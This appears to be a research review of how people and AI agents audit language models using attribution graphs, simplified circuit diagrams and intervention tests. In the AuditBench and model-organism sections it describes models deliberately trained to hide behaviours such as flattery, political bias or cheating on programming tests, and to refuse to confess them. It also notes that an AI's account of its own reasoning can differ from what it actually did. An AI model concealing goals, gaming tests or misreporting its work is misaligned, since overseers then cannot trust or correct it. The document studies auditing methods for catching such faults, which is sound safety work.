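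Their interactive viewer is the most important safeguard here. Clicking on an edge brings up its weight, its label and the texts behind the label, so a reader can compare the AI's shorter version with the graph it came from. Any AI summary in an audit should allow the same. If an assistant reports that "the model identified Texas and then named its capital", a person should be able to check five things:

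| Check | What the summary must supply |
|---|---|
| Does the route exist? | The number of every node on it and the weight and sign of every edge |
| Do the labels fit? | The texts behind each label |
| Is there a stronger route? | The strongest routes that the assistant left out, with their strengths |
| Does the answer depend on the route? | The exact settings of each intervention, with results for random features |
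| Was the search fair? | The assistant's instructions and a log of the nodes it opened |

A simple program can do the first check for every sentence in the summary, which will catch any route the assistant made up. The other checks need judgement, so a person may have time to check only a few sentences this way. The log matters more for an assistant than for a human auditor, because AI agents sometimes fail to use the tools they have, and an assistant's account of how it reached an answer may not match what it did.

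Auditors outside the company that built the model may not be able to open the graph. They can still ask the company for the evidence behind a few sentences of the summary. They should choose those sentences themselves after they receive the summary, because a company that doesn't know which ones they will choose has to keep the evidence for all of them.

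## What user studies of interpretability tools have found

All these checks rely on the assumption that a person can draw the right conclusion from the graph. No published controlled study appears to have tested this for attribution graphs or similar circuit diagrams. Arora and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that all earlier circuit tracing had relied on people interpreting features ad hoc, and nobody seems to have measured how often those people were right. Researchers who automated the work mostly scored the results with language models instead of human readers, as Patel and colleagues did.

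Summit, a 2019 tool by Hohman and colleagues, drew attribution graphs for image-recognition models. Each graph summarised how a model responded to a whole class of images rather than a single image. Hohman and colleagues demonstrated the tool with their own findings about one model and did not report an experiment with readers.

Huang and colleagues reviewed existing interfaces for looking inside AI models and found that most serve expert auditors, which makes the lack of user tests surprising.

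The closest evidence comes from studies of other interpretability tools, which can show whether people like or believe an explanation and whether it helps them catch mistakes. None of those tools displayed the connections between features, so the studies can't show whether people can follow a route through an attribution graph or weigh positive inputs against negative ones.

### The nearest studies

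In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people in the United States to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each person wrote instructions for the chatbot and then talked to it for up to ten minutes. Before the conversation, 42 people saw a circular chart of the chatbot's predicted traits, including empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

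The predictions came from the activity inside a small language model. For each trait, the researchers averaged the model's activity over responses that showed the trait and subtracted the average over responses that showed its opposite, which gave a direction. The chart's score for a trait was how far the activity at the end of the user's instructions lay along that direction.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) let people without an AI background experiment on a much larger model. Its tool uses the logit lens, which translates the model's activity at each layer into the closest words. Users can also copy activity from one prompt to another by dragging a cell. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but dragging in one cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris". The team held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students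 before designing the tool, tested its first version on another ten, and ran an experiment with 61 people.

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers investigate mistakes by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, a word printed over an image misled the model. In the other, the model assigned women to lower-status jobs than men. Participants first saw a ranked list of the features behind each prediction, then got sliders for switching a feature off or doubling its activity, a technique called activation steering.

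*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment, also with machine-learning practitioners. The experiment tested older tools that show how much each input, such as age or education, contributed to a prediction.

| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karny and colleagues | 80 members of the public | Design a chatbot | Chart of predicted traits, or definitions only |
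| Lincroft and colleagues, main experiment | 61 people without an AI background | Learn how language models produce text | PatchLens, or a guide to a model's parts |
| Labarta and colleagues | 8 researchers and engineers | Explain and correct an image model's mistakes | The same people before and after they got steering |
| Kaur and colleagues | 119 practitioners | Answer questions about a dataset and a model | Ready-made explanations, or ordinary programming tools |

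### Liking

People usually enjoy seeing inside a model. In Karny and colleagues' study, participants who had the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their desire to see it again at 6.05. All eight participants in Labarta and colleagues' study spoke well of steering, mainly because they could see its effect immediately.

But the chart did not change what people did. Both groups wrote about 1.6 versions of their instructions on average and sent a similar number of messages, and their final chatbots' predicted personalities did not differ significantly. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, because most sensible instructions would produce an acceptable chatbot for emotional support. If so, there was little the chart could help with, so its high helpfulness ratings are hard to take at face value.

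Comments about particular parts of a display are more useful than overall ratings. Seven of the eight practitioners valued the example images that showed what activated a feature, while four found the written descriptions confusing. This supports making the evidence for a label easy to find in a circuit diagram, although a page of example texts takes longer to absorb than a row of images.

Ten of the 13 participants in the PatchLens workshop said they were "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heatmaps, tables that use colour to show values, and several asked for something more direct. An adjacency matrix may therefore be a poor choice for an auditor who has never used one, even if it suits a dense graph.

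In the main PatchLens experiment, the comparison group used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model. PatchLens users rated their tool less mentally demanding (a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 8). They also explored more, with 21 of 32 writing a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. Many of these prompts reused the form of a tutorial question with new content. An auditor's first worked example may therefore influence which questions they ask later.

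People do not necessarily reach better conclusions with tools they like. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. In an exploratory analysis of their experiment, Kaur and colleagues found that accurate answers tended to come with lower confidence, lower usability ratings and more scepticism. This may be because people check a tool's output more carefully when they find it awkward, or because careful people judge tools more harshly.

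### Trust

Trust is how willing people are to accept a model's output or an explanation, and performance is how often they are right. Trust can rise while performance falls. In an invented example, an auditor has to accept or reject ten diagrams, of which six are sound and four are misleading.

| | Plain design | Persuasive design |
|---|---|---|
| Sound diagrams accepted | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Misleading diagrams accepted | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
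| Total accepted | 6 | 9 |
| Correct decisions | 8 | 7 |

A survey of trust would favour the persuasive design, even though it leads to more mistakes.

The chatbot study's evidence that the chart increased trust is weaker than it first appears. After the conversation, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 for those who had not. If the chart had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust. However, the chart group had also reported slightly more trust before seeing the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the chart may have had no effect.

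Even a clear increase in trust in the chatbot would not have been good news by itself, because the study did not measure whether people trusted good chatbots more than bad ones.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) examined how data scientists used two popular tools for explaining predictions. The team interviewed six people about common problems in their work, watched 11 others use the tools, and surveyed 197. Many participants trusted the explanations too much or applied them beyond what the methods could support. Some took the existence of an explanation as a sign that the model was accurate. A circuit diagram could have the same effect, because its detail can make a doubtful conclusion look well researched.

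The steering study's result is more hopeful, though tentative. When participants could only look at features, the two who expressed strong trust based it on how plausible the explanation seemed. Once participants had the sliders, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded. Three also wanted outside evidence, such as results on a full test set. One of them would not rely on two corrected examples for a medical system.

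This is the kind of trust an auditor should have, but the study can't show that steering produced it. Everyone got steering after they had become familiar with the interface and the task, and no comparison group continued without it. Only one of the eight understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, which are the permanent values learned in training, when it rescaled a feature's activity on one image. An auditor who made the same mistake might report a temporary test as a repair.

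Some people in the PatchLens workshop declined to say how much they trusted the logit lens, or said they trusted it because of the people running the session. Either response is reasonable for a beginner, but an auditor has to defend a conclusion without relying on the reputation of whoever made the diagram.

Teaching people how a model works does not necessarily fix misplaced trust. In an experiment by Puppart and Aru, cited by Lincroft and colleagues, a short lesson on a model's mechanism and limitations did not stop people from following its wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore more of the correct ones.

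### Prediction and understanding

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the model's behavior. Hase and Bansal used this test in 2020 with models that classified text or tabular data. People tried to predict a model's answers to new inputs, or how its answer would change when an input changed. The explanations rarely had a clear benefit. LIME helped with tabular data, and a method that compared an input with similar examples helped people predict the effect of a change.

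The method matters for circuit diagrams because an auditor who understands the Dallas graph should be able to predict what happens if the Texas features are suppressed. None of the recent studies measured this ability properly.

Karny and colleagues asked participants to predict their chatbot's traits, and the predictions differed significantly from the chart's scores on 11 of 15 traits. People tended to expect too much empathy and honesty and too little sycophancy. But they made these predictions before anyone saw the chart, so the result does not show that the chart helped. The study also treated the chart's scores as the correct answers, although they were unreliable for some traits. In a test with instructions written to express five levels of hallucination, the intended level explained only 34 per cent of the variation in the hallucination score. After the conversation, the researchers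 asked participants only how well they thought they could predict unwanted behaviour, and the chart made no significant difference to their answers.

The PatchLens experiment tested general knowledge with 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text, including the difference between a confident answer and a correct one. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers, compared with 8.66 for users of Transformer Explainer. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the two tools may have taught about equally well, but PatchLens was not much better.

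One question was arguably unfair because it relied on the word "weights", which only the other tool taught. Without that question, the gap shrank from 1.22 questions to 0.91. Participants took no test beforehand, so the experiment could not measure how much anyone learned.

The two groups rated their understanding almost equally, at 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer. On a rough conversion between the rating and accuracy scales, PatchLens users rated themselves above their accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one for Transformer Explainer users. This is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because each rating came from a single question and Lincroft and colleagues did not test the differences for individual topics.

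People who felt they understood more tended to score higher overall, whichever tool they used. The experiment could not establish whether people could tell which topics they understood. Auditors need that ability more than a sense of how much they understand overall, because they have to decide which of their own conclusions need another test.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) studied users' confidence with two older tools, LIME and SHAP. Participants who felt confident with SHAP tended to answer correctly, and those with more machine learning experience did better. Scores rose significantly after people saw examples that the model had misclassified and examples of how a different input would change the prediction, but six SHAP users said the misclassified examples confused them.

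Practice may explain part of that improvement. Still, it would take little work to put a contrasting prompt beside a circuit diagram, such as a prompt on which the supposed mechanism fails. The auditor could then predict the answer before seeing it.

### Finding errors

Of the four outcomes, finding a fault is the closest to an auditor's job, and the evidence on it is the most discouraging. Kaur and colleagues planted faults in a dataset used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For 10 per cent of the people above that income, they replaced the real age with 38, the average age in the data. The dataset also recorded each person's education twice. The study's 119 practitioners then answered questions about the data and the model.

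Some participants used static charts that explained the model's predictions, others used interactive dashboards, and a control group used ordinary programming tools. Participants with the static charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate.

The researchers explain this through "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. In their example, a model predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and someone has to find a change that would make it predict that a 37-year-old first-class passenger died. Raising the passenger's age to 70 would not change the prediction, because the passenger was in first class. But older people were less likely to survive, so a reader with a ready-made chart of age and survival may find that answer plausible and stop there.

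People in the control group could produce their own explanations, using some code and a link to a suitable tool that the researchers gave them, so the experiment does not show that looking at explanations is worse than having none. They also had to write the rest of the code, which accounts for some of the difference in time. The fairest reading is that people understood more when they had to build the analysis themselves. This suggests that an auditor who personally traces a few routes through a circuit may notice problems that someone who receives a finished diagram would miss.

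People using interactive dashboards still gave inaccurate answers, reported more mental effort and found their tools less usable, although Kaur and colleagues had expected the dashboards to make them think harder and answer more accurately. Interaction probably helped people follow lines in the graph-reading experiments, but deciding what the evidence means is a different task, and more controls may not help with it.

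The practitioners in Labarta and colleagues' study did much better. All eight corrected both mistakes in the image model:

| Outcome | Misleading word | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The faults were easy to diagnose, though. A person could often guess the cause from the image alone, and one participant asked for a case they could not have solved without the tool. Everyone eventually succeeded, so the study also can't show how much the tool helped.

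The most useful result for auditors comes from one participant who corrected the first mistake in four attempts without recognising the fault or identifying the responsible feature. Changing sliders until the answer is right can fix an example without explaining what went wrong. An auditor who records only the final successful intervention could present this kind of trial and error as a confident causal explanation.

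When steering, seven participants also suppressed a suspicious feature, while only two amplified a feature that supported the right answer. The interface may have encouraged suppression by ranking features according to their contribution to the wrong prediction. In a circuit diagram, a list of the strongest inputs could likewise lead auditors to investigate what produced an answer and neglect features that failed to prevent it.

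People have also searched language models for faults that researchers planted. In an exercise that Marks and colleagues reported in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. This shows that human auditors can succeed at a realistic task, but four teams are too few to show which tools were responsible for the success. Participants also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

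### When the investigators are AI agents

To get enough repetitions, researchers have replaced human auditors with AI agents. The largest such test is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it.

The investigators were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, with no people involved. Each agent could talk to its target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any was correct. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times. These are some of the results:

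| Extra tool | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI supplies openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. None of the 13 configurations included an attribution graph. The tool closest to one listed the target's most active features, learned by a sparse autoencoder, but did not show how they were connected, and it helped little overall.

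The feature list did help in some cases. For one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, agents found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs without the list and in 8 of 16 with it, because features related to regulation led them to ask the right questions. For another model, which cheated on programming tests, the list included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents asked generic questions about code and missed the cheating.

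A tool can reveal relevant evidence without helping the investigator reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

- **Agents neglected the tool.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never used it.
- **Poor evidence distracted them.** Agents that read the transcripts from the automated audit questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents spent questions on suspicions taken from the transcripts. Steering towards honesty made some models confess to faults they did not have.
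- **They could not work out what the evidence meant.** Checking a theory against a list of features is much easier than thinking of the theory in the first place.

A tool has to succeed at several steps in a row. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diagram contains the important clue 90 per cent of the time, the auditor looks at the clue in half of those cases, and recognises its meaning in 40 per cent of the cases where they look. The diagram then leads to the right conclusion 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18 per cent of the time. Making the diagram complete would raise this to only 20 per cent, while doubling the auditor's chance of recognising the clue would raise it to 36 per cent. Completeness scores measure only the first step.

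Human auditors may fail at different steps from AI agents. They could be better at recognising an unexpected pattern, or quicker to give up on a long list. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, so stronger agents may use the same tools better. The benchmark is good evidence that the gap exists for AI agents, but it doesn't measure how large the gap is for people.

The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Tools that looked at or changed the target's internal activity helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

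Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked more closely at this dependence in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. Wang and colleagues made 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The investigator was again an AI agent, this time running on Gemma 4 31B.

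Because of the gap reported in AuditBench, one study measured what the tools revealed separately from how well the agent identified the bias. A tool's usefulness depended on the bias. All three internal tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the agent's score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

The way a model was trained also affected how visible its bias was. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. An auditing tool that works on one set of deliberately faulty models may therefore fail on another, or on a model whose fault arose by accident.

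The agents often did not need to look inside the model. When they could only talk to it, their success correlated with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (r = 0.79). An auditor should read that reasoning before opening a graph, because it may already reveal the bias.

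## Whether a simpler diagram leads to better conclusions

Most studies of interpretability tools compared one tool with another or with no tool. They didn't vary how much of the same diagram people saw, so they can't show whether an auditor should start with a schematic or the full graph. Other experiments have varied how much people saw, using advice about body weight, apartment prices and the merger of two schools. The results are mixed, partly because a "simpler" diagram can differ from the original in three ways.

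### Three kinds of simplification

Rearranging a diagram changes only the positions of its nodes. In the Dallas circuit, moving nodes out of their token columns removed all five edge crossings and kept every node and edge. The reader loses no information as long as the labels still give each feature's layer and token.

Omitting and merging both lose information. Pruning removed the Houston feature from the six-node example, and the "US states" group hid a strong input from Texas by combining it with two inputs that opposed it. A reader can't tell from the finished diagram what information either step removed.

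A drawing can also suggest structure that the graph lacks. Bundled lines can seem to lead from an applicant's name to a refusal when the graph has no such path. A single "Texas" box can seem to connect "Dallas" to "Austin" when the only real path to "Austin" starts at "Houston".

The transcoder can cause a similar problem before anyone draws the diagram. For example, the cross-layer transcoder that merged the chain of Copenhagen features also hid an interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features. With per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues saw these features repeatedly reinforce each other. If the original model relies on this interaction, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

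Rearranging needs little defence, and false structure has none. The real dispute is about omitting and merging.

### The arguments for and against leaving things out

The main argument for leaving things out of a diagram is that people can hold only a few items in working memory and make mistakes as they search. A reader who interprets each arrow correctly 95 per cent of the time would get all seven arrows of a small schematic right 70 per cent of the time (0.95⁷), but all 50 arrows of a larger diagram only 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). A small diagram is also easier to test. Seven interventions can test every box in a seven-box schematic, while nobody could test 20,000 edges one at a time.

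The main argument against simplifying a diagram is that the part left out may contain the cause of the model's behavior. Readers can see that an arrow looks doubtful, but not that a box is missing, and a tidy picture may make them more certain than the evidence justifies. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety.

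Someone who already knows what causes a model's behavior can safely cut everything else from the diagram. In an audit, people are still looking for the cause, so simplifying the diagram could remove it.

### Diagrams cut to fit the question

The closest evidence comes from six experiments on cause-and-effect diagrams in *Less is more* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2023). Each question described a person with a goal, such as losing weight, and offered four suggestions. Some participants saw a full diagram of the topic, some saw only the paths relevant to the question, and others saw no diagram. Two of the experiments, instead of showing the relevant paths alone, showed the full diagram with those paths coloured orange.

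| Topic | No diagram | Relevant paths only | Relevant paths highlighted | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 68% | 84% | – | 68% |
| Twelve everyday topics | 59% | 73% | – | 60% |
| Body weight, new participants | 65% | – | 76% | 62% |
| Twelve everyday topics, new participants | 66% | – | 81% | 65% |

The full diagrams were no better than having no diagram. Those for the twelve everyday topics had only 12 nodes and 12 to 16 links, making them far smaller than the diagrams in which people fail to trace paths. A diagram can therefore be small enough to follow but still too large to help someone choose an answer.

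In another experiment, adding just two nodes and links to a diagram of the relevant paths lowered accuracy from 75 to 63 per cent. The additions should have helped, because Kleinberg and Marsh designed them to rule out one of the wrong answers.

These results support schematics less strongly than they appear to, because the researchers chose a target answer for each question and drew the simple diagram to show the path to it. Someone who already believes that the model used Texas as an intermediate step could draw an equally clear schematic showing that step, and it would probably lead auditors to the same conclusion whether or not it was true.

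This steering was strong in a question about a causal chain from food advertisements through diet to body weight. People could choose to skip the advertisements or to eat more vegetables, and neither answer was clearly correct. Without a diagram, 1 per cent chose to skip the advertisements. With the full diagram 12 per cent did, and with the simple one 44 per cent did, even though the simple diagram contained nothing that the full one lacked. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that people notice an early cause more when the diagram shows no competing causes. An auditor with a three-box schematic might likewise recommend changing whatever is in the first box.

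A small diagram helps only if it fits the question. *How causal information affects decisions* reports that simple causal diagrams led people with experience of a topic to make worse decisions than they made with no information. Kleinberg and Marsh think this happened because each diagram covered several possible decisions.

Auditors may also react to simple diagrams differently from the public. When Kleinberg and Marsh let people choose how much to see, those with graduate education who chose the simple diagram were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 78 or 79 per cent for people with less education. The researchers wonder whether highly educated people distrusted the simple diagrams because they expected other factors to matter. If so, that distrust hurt them here, but it would help someone whose diagram did omit a cause.

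### Seeing inside a model and missing its mistakes

Testing people with a diagram built around the right answer doesn't show whether they would notice a wrong answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City using a simple model that multiplied each property of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results.

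The researchers varied two things. The model used either two properties (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people either saw the numbers inside it or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments, all eight properties of each one, and the same predictions. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, they measured two gaps for each apartment:

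simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess at that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate of the price|

Suppose a person guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million, the model predicts $1.2 million, and the person then estimates the price at $1.1 million. Their simulation error is $0.2 million and their deviation is $0.1 million. A small deviation was good on ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than people, but a large deviation was better on apartments that the model badly overpriced.

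The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

| Experiment | Participants | Predicting the model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Best with two visible properties | No significant difference | Worse if the model was visible |
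| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | Best with two visible properties | No significant difference | Worse if the model was visible |
| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4. Warning about unusual apartments | 800 | Not tested | Not the focus | Worse if the model was visible, but only without the warning |

The column on following the model compares the visible two-property model with the hidden eight-property one. The simpler, visible model was easier to predict, but people did not follow it more closely when it was right. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect that added confidence.

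More surprisingly, people who could see the $350,000 figure that caused the model's mistake corrected the mistake less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from how odd the apartment was. People might also have kept their own estimates close to the model's high prediction because they had just worked it out.

The last two experiments fit this explanation. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and seeing inside it did no detectable harm. In the fourth, people who saw inside the model did worse than those who didn't, but the difference was no longer significant when a message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms.

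Predicting a model's output and noticing its mistakes are separate skills. Reducing eight properties to two improved people's predictions but had no strong effect on whether they noticed mistakes. People who could see the inner workings of the eight-property model were the worst at predicting its output and made the worst price estimates, according to an analysis not planned in advance. This suggests that showing all the detail at once is a bad default for circuit diagrams, but it does not show that simpler diagrams help auditors find faults.

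The experiments used one kind of model, one task and no experts, and an attribution graph is much harder to read than eight numbers. But a graph could distract auditors too, making them forget to check whether the prompt is strange or the answer is wrong. They should therefore read the prompt and answer and write down a judgement before opening the graph.

### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

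Charts are a simpler way to test whether a summary makes people overconfident about causes. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) showed 136 people the same invented data as a bar chart, a line graph, a scatter plot or a sentence. In one example, students who ate breakfast more often had higher grades. The data showed only a correlation, but people rated the claim that one thing caused the other at an average of 77 out of 100 with bars and 67 with a scatter plot.

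The bar chart had sorted the data into two groups, so the researchers tested the effect of grouping separately on 129 people, using variables called X and Y. Agreement with the causal claim averaged 85 with two groups, 83 with eight and 64 with sixteen. Among bar charts alone, though, agreement was higher with eight groups than with two.

Grouping may have made the relationship look stronger rather than more causal. As the number of groups rose from two to sixteen, agreement with the causal claim fell by 21 points, and agreement that X and Y were merely correlated fell by 22.5. In the first experiment, the topic also mattered much more than the type of chart.

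Later work broadly supports the main finding but not a ranking of chart types. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) describes a separate study in which people treated variables as causes when those variables only divided the data into groups. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024), the displayed association influenced causal judgements more in bar and line charts than in scatter plots, but each chart type showed a different type of data. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (2024) criticises earlier work for asking people to rate ready-made claims instead of observing what they conclude. Xiong and colleagues' first experiment partly answers this criticism, because people also wrote their own conclusions. About a third of these were causal with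 bar charts, compared with a fifth with scatter plots.

This applies only loosely to circuit diagrams, where an arrow is supposed to represent a cause. Merging many uneven effects into one arrow can make the cause look stronger or more certain than it is.

People also fail to notice when they have only part of the evidence. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024), 1,261 people read about a school that was running out of water and recommended whether it should merge with another school. Some read arguments for both sides, and others for only one.

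| Arguments people read | Recommended a merger |
|---|---|
| Both sides | 55% |
| Only those for merging | 88% |
| Only those for staying separate | 23% |

In the second experiment, people who had read one side found their information just as adequate as people who had read both found theirs. They were also more confident in their advice, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. The first experiment had given similar results. The participants read an article instead of a diagram, but a schematic that shows only one of two rival routes puts its reader in much the same position.

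People given a little information can reach worse conclusions than people given none. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, a short piece of medical information made people overconfident. In one experiment, they also diagnosed less accurately than people who received either no information or a longer version. In another, where people could decide when to stop searching, accuracy did not differ significantly.

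Adding a box marked "other" for everything the diagram leaves out may not be enough of a precaution, because research on fault trees suggests that people underestimate such boxes. A fault tree sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, such as the reasons a car won't start. *Fault trees* reports that people were quite insensitive to missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994) describe the same bias in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. When someone removes branches, people do not move all of those branches' probability to "all other". If the removed branches accounted for 40 per cent of failures and "all other" for 10 per cent, "all other" should rise to 50 per cent, but people would give a lower figure. According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

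*Fault trees* also found that people judged a branch more important when the tree showed it as two. If a schematic has three boxes for the Texas route and one for its rival, the reader may overrate the Texas route for that reason alone. Whoever draws the schematic should therefore merge features to the same degree on both routes.

### Testing a schematic by intervention

Since a simple diagram can persuade people whether or not it is right, someone has to check it against the model. An intervention does this by changing the activity of the features in one box and observing what happens to the rest. Ameisen and colleagues test a schematic roughly as follows:

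1. **Make a prediction.** The schematic implies which later boxes should weaken, which should stay the same and how the answer should change.
2. **Change the features.** The researchers usually reverse every feature in the box, so an activation of 4 becomes −4.
3. **Choose the layers.** Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, the researchers change what it writes in a chosen range of them, and otherwise keep the MLP outputs in that range at their original values.
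4. **Run the original model from the end of that range.** Later layers respond to the change, but the attention patterns stay as they were.
5. **Measure the result.** The researchers compare each later box's total activity, and the probability of each answer, with the original run.

Two of these choices limit what the test can show. Because attention stays fixed, an intervention can miss the same attention effects that the graph misses. The researchers also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect on the answer. An auditor should repeat the test with attention free to change, and should either choose the range in advance or report the results for every range tried.

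Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 is a good example because readers can make a clear prediction from the schematic. In the route for the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 ("_6") and 9 ("_9") activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which leads to a sum ending in 5. The route for the rough size puts the sum at about 92.

If the model computes the answer's last digit and its rough size by separate routes, disrupting the last digit of either input should change the last digit of the answer but keep it in the nineties. Suppressing "_6" gave 98, and suppressing "_9" gave 91. When the researchers suppressed the last-digit features, the rough-size route stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted that route but did not affect the last-digit route. This is good evidence that the two routes are largely separate.

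Without the 6, the model may have added 9 to itself, which would explain why 98 ends in 8, since 9 + 9 = 18. We can test the same rule on the other digit.

| Suppressed | Expected if the model adds the remaining digit to itself | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| "_6" | 9 + 9 = 18, so 98 | 98 |
| "_9" | 6 + 6 = 12, so 92 | 91 |

The second result doesn't fit the rule, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against relying on this sort of pattern. If both last digits had been random wrong digits, at least one would have matched the rule 21 per cent of the time (1 − (8/9)² ≈ 0.21). There was also little reason to expect the rule to hold, because reversing the "_6" features is not the same as replacing the 6 with a 9. A report that mentioned only the 98 would be simpler and more convincing, but it would suggest a mechanism that the other test contradicts.

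### Why one prompt is not enough

Even if both results had matched, they would have come from a single sum. If the two-route mechanism worked for only one sum in 20, a researcher picking a sum at random would still have a 5 per cent chance of choosing one where it worked.

Labels that fit one set of prompts often fail on others. Researchers had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the word or piece of a word just before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

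Interventions on whole boxes are also a coarse test, because they show whether a group of features pushes the answer in the right direction but not whether each feature has the predicted effect. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every layer. The longest routes in a diagram therefore most need testing in the original model.

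The addition circuit has better support than most because the researchers examined features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found a more general version of the same structure in the connections between those features, which is much stronger evidence for a general mechanism than 36 + 59 alone. Those connections belong to the replacement model, however, so the original model might still add differently. Auditors will rarely be able to test a behaviour this thoroughly, so they should usually limit their conclusions to the prompts they tested.

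### When to simplify and what to show

A simpler diagram helps most when the auditor has a specific question and independent evidence about which parts of the graph matter. It makes conclusions less accurate when the answer depends on parts that the simplification removed or merged. The effect varies between the auditor's five questions.

| Auditor's question | Effect of a simple diagram | Main risk |
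|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Usually helps | Many weak inputs disappear, although their total is large |
| Is there an intermediate step? | Helps, if an intervention confirms the step | Readers overlook a direct route that bypasses it |
| Do two routes compete? | Helps only if both routes are present | The stronger route looks like the whole explanation |
| Is an expected cause absent? | Usually harms | Readers mistake an omitted cause for an absent one |
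| Do two prompts use the same mechanism? | Depends on the grouping | Different groupings create or hide a difference |

These judgements extrapolate from other kinds of diagram, because nobody has compared simple and full attribution graphs on readers.

One possible remedy is to show a simple view, note what it omits, and let the reader open the full graph. Kleinberg and Marsh's highlighting experiments support part of this idea, since people did better when the relevant paths were highlighted within the full diagram. But highlighting made no significant difference on questions about an invented contest between dancing aliens, where people had no prior knowledge to rely on. An auditor looking at unfamiliar features may be in a similar position.

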